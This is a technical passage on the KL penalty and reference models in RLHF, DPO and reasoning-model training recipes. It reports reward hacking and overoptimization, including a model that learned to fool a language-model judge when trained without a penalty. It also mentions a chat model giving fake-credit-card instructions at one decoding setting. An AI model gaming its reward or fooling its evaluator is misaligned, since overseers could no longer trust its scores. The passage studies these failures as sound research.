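Korbak and colleagues reject that view of the penalty and argue that the penalized objective is a way of doing Bayesian inference, which updates prior probabilities using evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) represents the evidence, and the tilted reference is the posterior.

In the three-answer example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged and makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0. Their exponentials, 0.14, 0.37 and 1, can serve as the probabilities that a judge would accept A, B and C. If the reference model gives an answer and the judge accepts it, then by Bayes' rule the answer was A, B or C with probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, which is exactly the optimum at β = 1. A policy trained to this optimum therefore has the same distribution of answers as the reference model's accepted answers.

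On this account the penalty is principled, because it turns maximizing reward into approximating a posterior. The account distinguishes two ways training can fail. Developers can specify the wrong posterior, for example with a poor reward model, or specify the right one and fail to reach it. Discarding unacceptable responses and sampling again also approximates the same kind of posterior, without training.

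Korbak and colleagues support the argument by observing that language models degenerate under reinforcement learning without divergence minimization, and that divergence minimization works well on its own. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, which trains a model to match a target distribution and gets comparable results. They conclude that matching a distribution accounts for the success of RLHF. The first observation now has less support than the second, since many reasoning models have trained successfully on verifiable rewards with no KL penalty.

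Another problem with the Bayesian account is that it does not specify how strong the evidence should be. Halving β squares each likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. At the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, the reward counts about 33 times as heavily as it would at β = 1. The designers chose that setting because it worked, not because human judgments had become 33 times more informative. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on such choices and does not explain why, in RLHF experiments, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL.

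Their argument draws on a broader framework that treats decision-making as inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that a popular version of this framework can perform poorly even on very basic problems, because it doesn't consider how an agent's actions affect what it will learn. A small modification fixes the method. This criticism doesn't change the formula for the tilted reference, but it is relevant to whether training reaches the tilted reference, because a policy that almost never tries C has little chance of learning that C is the best answer.

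In an online discussion of the argument, Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, called staying close to the original distribution more of a hack and said designers should ideally work out what they care about and optimize that. His own reasons for limiting KL were to keep the policy exploring and to make it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

Some evidence supports the second reason. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, on human judgments of the policy's latest outputs. For summarization, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model in about two-thirds of comparisons. For the simpler style tasks, retraining made no clear difference. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted also predicts a benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage and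 a and b unchanged, the final gold score rises by b · d · ln k. They did not test this prediction.

If the reward model keeps being retrained, the policy must change slowly but can eventually move far from where it started, which a moving reference would allow. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the overoptimization study, said in the same discussion that developers who tune PPO well can remove the KL term from the reward, because PPO's local limit already controls how fast the policy changes. He was speaking of training that optimizes the policy only a small amount, and expected that more intensive optimization might bring back the problem of exploration.

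Some safety researchers want the KL penalty to do more than limit how fast the model changes, because they hope to use language models as predictors, which describe what would probably happen under given conditions and do not pursue goals. Suppose such a model writes weather reports, and training gives a reward of 1 to any report that mentions rain and 0 to any other. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of a dry report relative to a rainy one fall by a factor of about 22,000, but the odds of rainy reports relative to each other stay the same, so the model still predicts what rainy days are like. Without the penalty, a model that always produced the same rainy report would earn full reward. For this use, the penalty has to be part of the training objective. Stopping training early at the same KL may not work, because the relative odds of rainy reports could have changed.

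One participant also argued for staying close because people may never be able to give reliable feedback on complex questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth. Korbak similarly argued for being suspicious of the reward model. If human text already reflects much of what people value, the reward model only has to be right about text that resembles it. The disagreement with Christiano is thus partly about how good feedback will become. The better the reward, the less there is to gain from the prior, except for people who want a predictor in the first place.

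### When the code optimizes something else

Much training code does not follow the gradient of the written objective, contrary to the assumption made so far. Training code estimates KL from sampled responses, and an accurate estimate of its value can still give the wrong gradient.

Three estimates are in common use. With δ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response, they are

- k1 = −ln δ
- k2 = ½ · (ln δ)²
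- k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

Both k1 and k3 equal the true KL on average, but many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. They can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Ziegler and colleagues put k1 in the reward, where the program treats it as a plain number that raises or lowers the reward for a response. GRPO, a variant of PPO that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, puts k3 in the loss, where the software differentiates it.

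The position matters because changing a policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response comes up, and both affect the KL. Software that differentiates a loss on a fixed set of samples accounts only for the change in log-ratios. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this implies for each estimate.

With k1 in the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient because its probabilities do not depend on the policy being trained. The remaining term averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise, even though the reported KL is still correct. Putting k1 in the reward works because that placement ignores only this term.

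With k3 in the loss, the average gradient for a single choice is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref). The optimum is then the policy that one exact trust-region step with KL(old ‖ new) would reach from the reference. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. Its KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.70 nats, almost three times that of the intended optimum, and its probability of C is about twice as high.

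*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly each version pulls a response back toward the reference. The correct strength is −ln δ, where δ is the reference's probability for the response divided by the policy's, while k3 in the loss gives 1 − δ. If the policy has made a response 20 times as likely as the reference did, the correct pull is 3.0 and k3's is 0.95, and k3's stays below 1 however much more likely the response becomes. If the policy has made a response one-twentieth as likely, the correct pull is 3.0 in the other direction and k3's is 19. GRPO uses k3 in the loss, so its penalty is weak against text that the reference would hardly ever produce, which is where a learned reward is least reliable, and can cause very large updates when a common response becomes rare. Liu and colleagues also prove that k2 in the loss gives the correct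 gradient, although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

In a long response, an early token affects which contexts come later, and therefore how much KL accumulates there. Tang and Munos show that penalizing each token separately in the loss misses this effect. For k3, the resulting update is not even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The optimum for the reversed KL is therefore exact when the model makes one choice among three answers, but only a rough guide for a response of a thousand tokens.

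*A Comedy of Estimators* tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with verifiable rewards, using β values between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate | Position | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable, best final scores |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
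| k3 | Loss | Reversed KL at each token | Stable, lower final scores |

Runs with k1 in the loss that stayed stable performed much like runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts. A plausible explanation for the collapse with k3 in the reward is that k3 is positive whichever way the policy has moved, so it lowers the reward of responses that have become too rare as well as those that have become too common, and training then makes the rare ones even rarer.

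At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on both models. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. However, the two versions restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β, and smaller values of β gave higher scores with both. Some of the difference may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than the accuracy of its gradient.

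The correct gradient is also harder to obtain in large systems that train on samples from older policies, where none of the four combinations is exact unless the code reweights samples for the change in policy. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO applies this correction automatically to a penalty in the reward, but code that puts the penalty in the loss usually omits it. In the tests with stale samples in *A Comedy of Estimators*, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss nevertheless both prevented instability that appeared with no penalty. A penalty can therefore stabilize training even when its gradient is wrong for the stated objective.

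## Direct preference optimization: a reference model without a penalty term

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked one response as better. It starts from the same penalized objective as RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its loss includes the reference model, but training never computes a KL divergence. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), DPO "implicitly enforces a KL constraint". This is true when the data cover every response and people sometimes disagree. Real data usually omit most responses and record only one opinion per pair, which weakens or removes the constraint.

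### From the tilted reference to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the tilted reference, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. Its formula normally gives the best policy for a known reward. They solved it for the reward instead:

r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z

Z is a sum over all possible responses and has far too many terms to compute, but comparing two responses doesn't require it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 73% if y₁'s reward is higher by 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · ln Z term, which cancels in the subtraction.

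The last step replaces π* with the policy being trained. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, making the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimizing

loss = −ln σ( β · ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

averaged over all pairs. The quantity β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is called the implicit reward. The name describes a calculation from two models' probabilities and does not by itself show what the trained model would favor.

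DPO is a classifier that predicts which response people preferred, using implicit rewards as scores. For each pair of responses, training needs only their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and it draws no samples from the policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that β is the coefficient of a KL penalty in RLHF, but in DPO it scales the margin between two log-ratios.

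Suppose C beat B in one comparison. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance that C wins is 50%. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of C relative to B with strength β · σ(−m), where m is C's implicit reward minus B's. This strength starts at β/2 and shrinks as m grows.

### When the reference works like a penalty

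Suppose many people compare every pair among the three answers A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They prefer C to B in 73% of comparisons. Training on those comparisons raises C's implicit reward relative to B's, and training on the other 27% lowers it. The two effects cancel when the implicit rewards differ by exactly 1. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, which is also the RLHF optimum.

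In direct preference optimization, β has the same effect on the optimum as in RLHF. Changing the reference model also changes the optimum, so the reference is part of the objective even though the loss has no penalty term.

DPO and RLHF can share an optimum even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved this for the case where RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits the choices. The proof assumes that such a reward exists, and often it does not.

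### When one answer always wins

Suppose instead that everyone prefers C to B. No finite difference in reward gives a 100% probability of preferring C, so increasing the difference always lowers the loss, and training keeps pushing the ratio of C's probability to B's toward infinity. Azar and colleagues showed that this happens at every β. In a small test with three answers and one comparison of each pair, DPO converged to always giving the overall winner, whatever β they used.

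β still affects the speed. With a larger β, a smaller change in the policy produces the same margin, so the push fades sooner. Under plain gradient descent on the log-ratio itself, with a learning rate of 1, a million steps multiply the odds of C over B by about a million at β = 1 and by about 30 at β = 5. Both would keep growing with more steps. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, put it this way: β can slow the approach to a degenerate solution, but "it cannot alter the final destination". For such pairs, β and the reference act as a stabilizer instead of as part of the objective.

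The judgments of a pair are often unanimous because most datasets contain only one or a few of them. Even if 80% of people prefer C, three people asked at random will all choose it about half the time. What a network learns from other pairs may limit how closely it fits any one pair, but a model with billions of parameters has enough capacity to fit each pair separately.

RLHF's reward model learns from the same data, and its best-fitting rewards would be infinite too. But Azar and colleagues note that regularization leaves the reward model underfitted in practice, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. Fisch and colleagues restored it by first training a reward model, then training the policy until differences in its implicit reward matched differences in the reward model's scores. This did about as well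 as earlier methods on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

Azar and colleagues changed the objective instead. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats a comparison response. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance. The resulting loss for each pair is

( ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )²

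IPO thus gives the log-ratio a target, and overshooting it raises the loss. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one is always preferred, DPO raises the preferred answer's probability to 100% at any β. IPO raises it to 62% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 0.1.

### Answers missing from the data

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses without keeping either one close to its reference probability. The same is true of DPO. If a dataset compares only responses B and C, the loss fixes the ratio between their probabilities but doesn't constrain the probability of a third response, A. A policy that never gives A and a policy that gives A 99% of the time can both minimize the loss, while the RLHF optimum gives A 40% of the time.

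The gap is more serious for responses that the reference would almost never produce. Suppose there is a nonsensical fourth answer, D, which the reference gives one time in a billion and which appears in no comparison. A policy that gives D 90% of the time can still minimize the DPO loss, even though its KL from the reference is about 18 nats. In RLHF with rewards between 0 and 2 and β = 1, D could become at most 7.4 times as likely as under the reference, even if the reward model mistakenly gave it the top score.

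*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves this contrast formally. If the learned rewards never exceed R′ in absolute value, the KL of the RLHF optimum is at most 2R′/β. DPO has no such bound. Even when its implicit rewards are accurate on average for responses drawn from the reference, its KL can be infinite if the reference gives some response zero probability. Language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so their KL is finite, but it can still be very large. The results differ because RLHF computes its penalty on responses the current policy generates, whereas DPO uses only responses already in the dataset.

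The same freedom lets the preferred response become rarer. Suppose that C always beats B, and training moves A, B and C to probabilities of 98.999%, 0.001% and 1%. C has fallen from 5% to 1%, but the DPO loss at β = 1 is now almost zero because C has become 1,000 times as likely as B.

Fisch and colleagues used a toy model that ignores word order to analyze how DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses. If "the film was great fun" is preferred to "the film was great trash", training raises the score of "fun" and lowers that of "trash". The scores of the four shared words don't change, so probability eventually moves from the preferred sentence to "fun fun fun fun fun". Real language models are far more complex, but researchers have repeatedly seen the probability of preferred responses fall during DPO.

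A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always bad. Song and colleagues point out that the best response may be missing from the dataset, in which case training a good policy requires lowering the probability of both responses in a pair. For instance, if medium-length summaries beat long ones, a network might correctly generalize that short ones are better still. It might also generalize too far and produce summaries that are too short, and nothing in the loss prevents this.

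An explicit KL term can make it possible to learn from rejected responses alone. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derived a method that does this by lowering the probability of those responses and penalizing KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can be estimated from the reference model's samples. In their experiments, the method needed this penalty to learn from rejected responses, but not to learn from preferred responses alone.

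### How far trained models drift

These arguments describe what the loss permits, but real runs stop early. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses, including DPO and IPO (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). After one pass through the data, each run's KL clearly depended on β. This is compatible with the theory, because β controls how fast the policy moves even when it does not control where the policy would end up.

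As KL grew, the quality of the summaries first rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for RLHF also fitted these runs, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Weakly constrained runs often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. IPO reached lower KLs than DPO at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Part of that advantage may arise because the same β does not constrain the model equally in the two losses.

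Song and colleagues tested the effect of adding an explicit penalty. They kept the DPO loss on the original pairs but also sampled unlabeled responses from the current policy and used them to penalize KL(π ‖ π_ref). The task was again summarizing Reddit posts, with outputs of at most 53 tokens.

| Model size | Method | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
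| 1.4 billion | DPO with KL penalty | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO with KL penalty | 49.0 | 50.5% |

Adding a KL penalty to the DPO loss cut the KL divergence by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and the summaries improved. This suggests that the reference model in the DPO loss doesn't have the same effect as a KL penalty. However, both models are small and were tested on only one task, and a larger β in the DPO loss might have achieved some of the same reduction.

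DPO controlled drift well in an easier setting. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply both the preferences and the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL value, even when PPO had access to the true reward. They evaluated each run every 100 steps, so the comparison includes models from partway through training.

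Later work has mostly tried to strengthen or adapt the restraint. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives each preference pair its own β, with larger values for pairs whose labels look doubtful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) takes the same approach as Song and colleagues, learning from fixed comparisons while estimating KL on the policy's own unlabeled responses. It also notes that this approach is limited because a bound on the average KL can still let a single response become vastly more likely than before.

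### Removing the reference

Some methods drop the reference model from the loss. In the simplest form, the loss keeps β and compares only ln π(y_w) with ln π(y_l). SimPO, the best known of these methods, also adjusts for the length of the response.

The motive is a mismatch between training and use. DPO rewards a policy for preferring the better response more than the reference did, but a user sees only what the policy produces. In the three-answer example with exact data, a policy trained with DPO at β = 1 still produces B almost twice as often as C, although 73% of people prefer C. This is correct under the RLHF objective, because the reference favored B so strongly, but *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a fault. If the reference made the rejected response 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and training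 has cut this to 2.7 times, the DPO push at β = 1 has fallen to a quarter of its initial strength even though the policy still favors the rejected response.

They found that reference models favored the rejected response in a large share of pairs in a popular dataset. Even a reference already trained with SimPO did so in about 45% of pairs. Their remedy keeps the reference's margin when it agrees with the human choice and sets it to zero when it disagrees. This produced an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO across two standard tests of instruction following.

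Removing the reference from DPO is mathematically the same as using a reference that makes every response equally likely, so it differs from removing the penalty from RLHF. With exact data at β = 1, the best policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whereas RLHF without a penalty would always choose C. The table shows the best ratio of C's probability to B's at β = 1 when the data compare only those two. The original model's ratio is 0.20.

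| Loss | C wins 73% of comparisons | C always wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.54 | No limit |
| IPO | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Reference-free | 2.7 | No limit |

When C always wins, DPO and the reference-free loss push the policy toward the same result, because the reference only shifts a log-ratio that grows without limit. This may partly explain why reference-free methods work, and often better than DPO. They still start from the original model and train for a limited number of steps, which keeps the policy fairly close to that model without a reference in the loss. But Yuan and colleagues report that dropping the reference makes training less robust, as one would expect if its main role in practice is to stabilize training.

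### Replacing the reference each round

Iterated DPO trains in rounds, and many versions use the latest model as the reference for the next round. In these versions, with exact data, each round has the same effect as an exact trust-region step. A single round has the same optimum as RLHF with that round's reference, but over many rounds the reference only slows the policy's move toward always giving the highest-reward answer.

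Developers who change the reference model often also collect new comparisons between the latest model's responses, which addresses the separate problem of responses missing from the data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even unlimited data from a fixed source can leave DPO's solution arbitrary for responses that the source never produces. New samples help with this whether or not the reference changes, so a developer who changes both cannot tell from an improvement alone which change caused it.

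*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the two effects for IPO. The IPO optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β), where w(y) is how often y beats the responses sampled for comparison. Changing the reference changes π_ref(y), and changing the source of the samples changes w(y). In the three-answer example, C's win rate exceeds B's by 0.15 if every opponent is A and by 0.23 if every opponent is B, so the same β restrains the policy more when the opponents are A.

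Yuan and colleagues also cite findings that updating the reference during training reduces overoptimization. This is surprising, since the exact calculation predicts that these updates increase drift from the original model. The benefit presumably comes from something the calculation leaves out, such as the path training takes or its effect on responses missing from the data.

### Changing β after training

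Someone who has both the reference and the tuned model can imitate a different β without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived the method from the tilted reference. At the optimum, the tuned model's probability for a response divided by the reference's is exp(r/β)/Z. Raising this ratio to a power λ turns exp(r/β) into exp(λr/β), which is the tilt for a coefficient of β/λ:

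π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_tuned(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ

A λ of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 2 is equivalent to halving β. In the three-answer example, applying λ = 2 to the optimum for β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, exactly the same as the optimum for β = 0.5.

For text, the method works one token at a time. Each model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The method adds λ times the tuned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, and samples the next token from the result. This only approximates the exact mixture over whole responses, which would also depend on how each response might continue.

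The approximation worked well in a summarization test. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a model at β = 0.1 and used the approximation to imitate models trained at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. A language model acting as judge rated the results similar in quality to those of models retrained at each value. They also applied the method to Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained with DPO, and asked it how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions, at λ = 1 it advised against the idea, and at λ = 10 its warnings began to lose coherence.

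The method also shows where β is stored after training. The optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to β, r/β, so neither value can be recovered separately from the tuned model's probabilities. Comparing them with the reference's probabilities gives only r/β, up to a constant, and λ scales this ratio. Using λ therefore requires running the reference alongside the tuned model, which doubles the time and memory needed. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training another model to match the mixture, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for a way to build the control into a single model. Ordinary training with a KL penalty or DPO leaves no known setting in the model that provides this control.

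For models trained with DPO, even the label β/λ is imprecise. If the data pushed some log-ratios toward infinity, their final values depend on when training stopped, and λ scales those values.

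## Reasoning recipes that drop, keep or reset the penalty

A reasoning model writes out a chain of steps, often thousands of tokens long, before giving its answer. Developers train such models mostly on problems with verifiable rewards. This weakens one of the main arguments for a KL penalty, because there is no learned reward model that could misjudge unfamiliar text. From 2025 on, many published recipes left the penalty out, while others kept a very small one or periodically replaced the reference model. Even recipes with no penalty usually limit how far each update can move the policy, so they keep some control over divergence.

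### DeepSeek-R1: a small penalty with a moving reference

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known early recipe, which used a KL penalty. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model, one trained only to predict text. The rewards came from simple rules that checked the answer and its format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek used GRPO. For each question, the policy writes a group of 16 responses. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the average reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. The objective also includes PPO's clipping and a KL penalty, which is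 computed with the k3 estimate in the loss.

This penalty was very weak, with a coefficient β of 0.001. Its pull on a token that had become more likely than under the reference model was therefore always below 0.001, while advantages are typically around 1. The pull could reach 1 only if a token became about 1,000 times less likely.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so it had 26 successive references. With the standard KL and exact optimization, 26 rounds at β = 0.001 end at the same policy as one round at β of about 0.00004. R1-Zero therefore had a KL penalty throughout training, but the penalty did almost nothing to keep it near the original base model.

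DeepSeek also used loose clipping in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It set ε to 10, where PPO typically uses 0.2. A token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping took effect, and clipping never limited a decrease, because the lower bound, 1 − ε, was negative. According to DeepSeek, a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

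In RLHF, the KL penalty helps keep the model's language consistent and limit reward hacking, but DeepSeek used other methods for both. R1-Zero often mixed languages within one chain of reasoning, so DeepSeek added the share of words in the right language to R1's reward, which slightly reduced performance. In its second stage, R1 also learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek found that long training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

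### Recipes with no reference penalty

Two months after DeepSeek's report, *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty. *DAPO* argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, but a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary.

That reason is incomplete, because large drift is harmless only if the reward stays accurate far from the starting model. DAPO meets this condition fairly well. It mainly rewards correct final answers, and it uses training problems rewritten so that every answer is an integer, which a program can check easily.

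The results cannot show whether dropping the penalty helped. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 30 points on AIME 2024 after plain GRPO and 50 after the full recipe. The team added five changes one at a time, and each raised the score by 1 to 8 points, but removing the KL penalty was not one of them.

One of DAPO's five changes loosened the clipping. Under plain GRPO, the policy soon gave nearly identical responses to some questions, a problem known as entropy collapse (entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability). Clipping holds back rare tokens much more than common ones, so DAPO raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower limit at 0.2.

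*MiroMind-M1* (2025), another recipe for mathematics, omits the KL penalty for a similar reason, to let long reasoning emerge. It also warns that a model trained this way can drift far from the original and behave worse. To counter this, it penalizes repetitive text, more heavily the earlier the repetition begins. A 7-billion-parameter model trained more stably with this repetition penalty than without it.

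*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also sets β to zero, even though agents that carry out long tasks are harder to train stably. Its agents use a computer's command line and take up to 64 steps per task. The team replaced PPO's clipping with DPPO, using a threshold of 0.1 on the change in a sampled token's probability. A 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks.

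Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after about 300 steps. They made training more stable with three changes, none of which ties the model to its starting point. They computed the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, which reduced the mismatch between the training and inference engines. They also sampled 32 responses per task instead of 8 and made the agents' simulated computers more reliable. They were surprised that reducing noise from this infrastructure could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000.

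*Terminal-RSI* (2026), a more recent recipe for the same kind of agent, uses PPO's clipping and sets the KL coefficient to zero. It notes that the tilted-reference formula therefore does not describe the recipe's objective.

Developers of larger models differ on whether to keep the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it to let the model change more, while Kimi K2's developers kept a penalty for stability.

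### Does a good starting model need the penalty?

Two teams have drawn opposite conclusions about when to use the penalty. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model in several stages. They began with reinforcement learning on a base model, penalizing divergence from a frozen reference to keep training stable. The resulting policy then wrote several solutions to each question. The team kept the shortest correct one, cut redundant passages from it, and fine-tuned the original base model on these solutions. They ran the second stage of reinforcement learning on this fine-tuned model without a penalty, because they considered it a strong starting point and thought a penalty would needlessly restrict exploration.

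In NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason coherently from training on R1's outputs. They suggest that arguments for dropping the penalty often apply to base models, and that a model that can already reason coherently benefits from keeping it.

Both positions make sense, because a good starting model has more to lose from drift but is also less likely to need help avoiding an early collapse. To settle the question, someone would have to run the same recipe from both kinds of starting model, with and without the penalty, because the two projects differ in too many other ways, including a more than 600-fold difference in model size.

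### What still limits divergence

| Recipe | Date | Reference penalty | Other control | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | β = 0.001, new reference every 400 steps | Loose clipping, ε = 10 | Standard part of GRPO |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | None | Clipping, 0.2 down and 0.28 up | Reasoning models move far from the start anyway |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 2025 | β = 0.0001, occasional resets | Clipping, 0.2 down and 0.4 up | Stability and varied outputs |
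| *TMAX* | June 2026 | None | DPPO, threshold 0.1 | DPPO was more stable than GRPO |
| *Ring-Zero*, stage 1 | July 2026 | Frozen reference | Cap on the weight of each token | Stability |
| *Ring-Zero*, stage 2 | July 2026 | None | Same cap | Strong starting model, freer exploration |

A recipe with a reference penalty can allow more change per update than one without. In R1, which has the penalty, a token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further. In DAPO, which doesn't, clipping did this after a rise of 28%. DAPO also takes 16 gradient steps on each batch of samples, so the policy has already changed by the time it uses the last samples. Removing the clipping as well would have been a very different experiment from removing only the KL term.

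The cap in *Ring-Zero* limits how much any one token can count but, unlike PPO's clipping, keeps every token in the gradient. Tang and colleagues chose it because a base model gives very low probabilities to the tokens that begin a chain of reasoning, and PPO's clipping would often remove those tokens from the gradient.

Some experiments have almost no explicit control over how far the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues take only one gradient step per batch, so the policy they update is the one that produced the samples, and clipping has no effect. In their runs without a penalty, only general settings such as the learning rate, a limit on the size of the gradient and the number of steps restrained the policy. Even then, the policy tends to stay fairly close to where it started, as Lambert describes, because it can't be rewarded for responses it never produces.

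### Experiments with and without the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues made the clearest comparison by training two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one version of the experiment, a rule-based program checked the answers. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged them and was given the correct solution. The table shows true accuracy on the test problems.

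| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When a program did the checking, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and barely changed the larger model's. When a language model was the judge, the larger model learned to fool the judge without the penalty and ended up far worse than it had started. Adding the penalty prevented this. These results fit the common practice of dropping the penalty for verifiable rewards and keeping it for learned ones. However, the team used β = 0.05, 50 times R1's coefficient, and did not tune it for these tasks. A weaker penalty might have hurt the smaller model less.

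Even a weak penalty can slow learning. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. When the model began to produce nonsensical and repetitive text, its developers tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001. The reward then leveled off, while it kept rising in a run without the penalty. They fixed the text problem instead by strictly limiting the size of the gradient.

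*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training a model to answer visual-spatial questions easily collapsed without a KL term, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. Its authors suggest that the nature of these problems may be the reason.

At β = 0.0001, a drift of 100 nats gives a penalty of only 0.01, or 1% of the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. Two effects could explain why such a small coefficient was enough, though the study tests neither. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages in GRPO are zero, and the penalty is the only term left in the gradient for that question. GRPO's usual k3 estimate also grows very steeply when a common token becomes rare.

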